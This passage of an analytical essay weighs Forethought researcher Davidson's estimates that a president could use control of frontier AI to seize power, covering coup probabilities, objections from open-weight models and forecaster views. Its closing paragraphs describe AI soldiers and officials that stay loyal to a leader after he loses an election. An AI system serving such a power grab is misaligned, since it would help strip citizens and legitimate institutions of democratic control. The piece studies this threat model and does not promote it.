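This is already higher than 10%, and Davidson wondered whether to add the risk from presidents to the risk from companies. If each route had a 16% chance of leading to a coup and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be about 29%. The estimate is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously rather than as a measurement.

The most obvious objection is that these scenarios require AI that does not yet exist, which Forethought accepts. Models have become much better at hacking since its report, as the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions showed, but replacing soldiers is much harder. Davidson acknowledged that this might seem a long way off, but expected military competition to bring it surprisingly soon. A president who doubted that robots would obey him would also hesitate to give them control of the army, though he might wrongly trust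 them.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are another reason for doubt. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best models by only about four months, so a president who withheld a model from the public might have little time before others could use something similar. This is a good objection to the scenario that relies on exclusive access, but it would weaken if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a few months could then be a very large lead. Open models offer much less protection against loyal robot soldiers because, as Davidson notes, nobody else can install their own AI on robots that the government controls.

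Critics can also argue that a president has simpler means, such as pressure on the press, selective prosecutions and changes to election rules. Forecasters take those dangers seriously. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* collected forecasts as of 8 October 2025, including estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3% chance that Trump would remain in power beyond 2028. Neither forecast is about AI, and many of the questions have poor criteria for deciding the answer, according to the post.

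A president could begin a power grab, and do a great deal of damage, without controlling a frontier developer. But without that control, he would still depend on people who may abandon him when he becomes unpopular. Control of a developer would matter most then, if it gave him AI soldiers and officials that would stay loyal after he lost an election.
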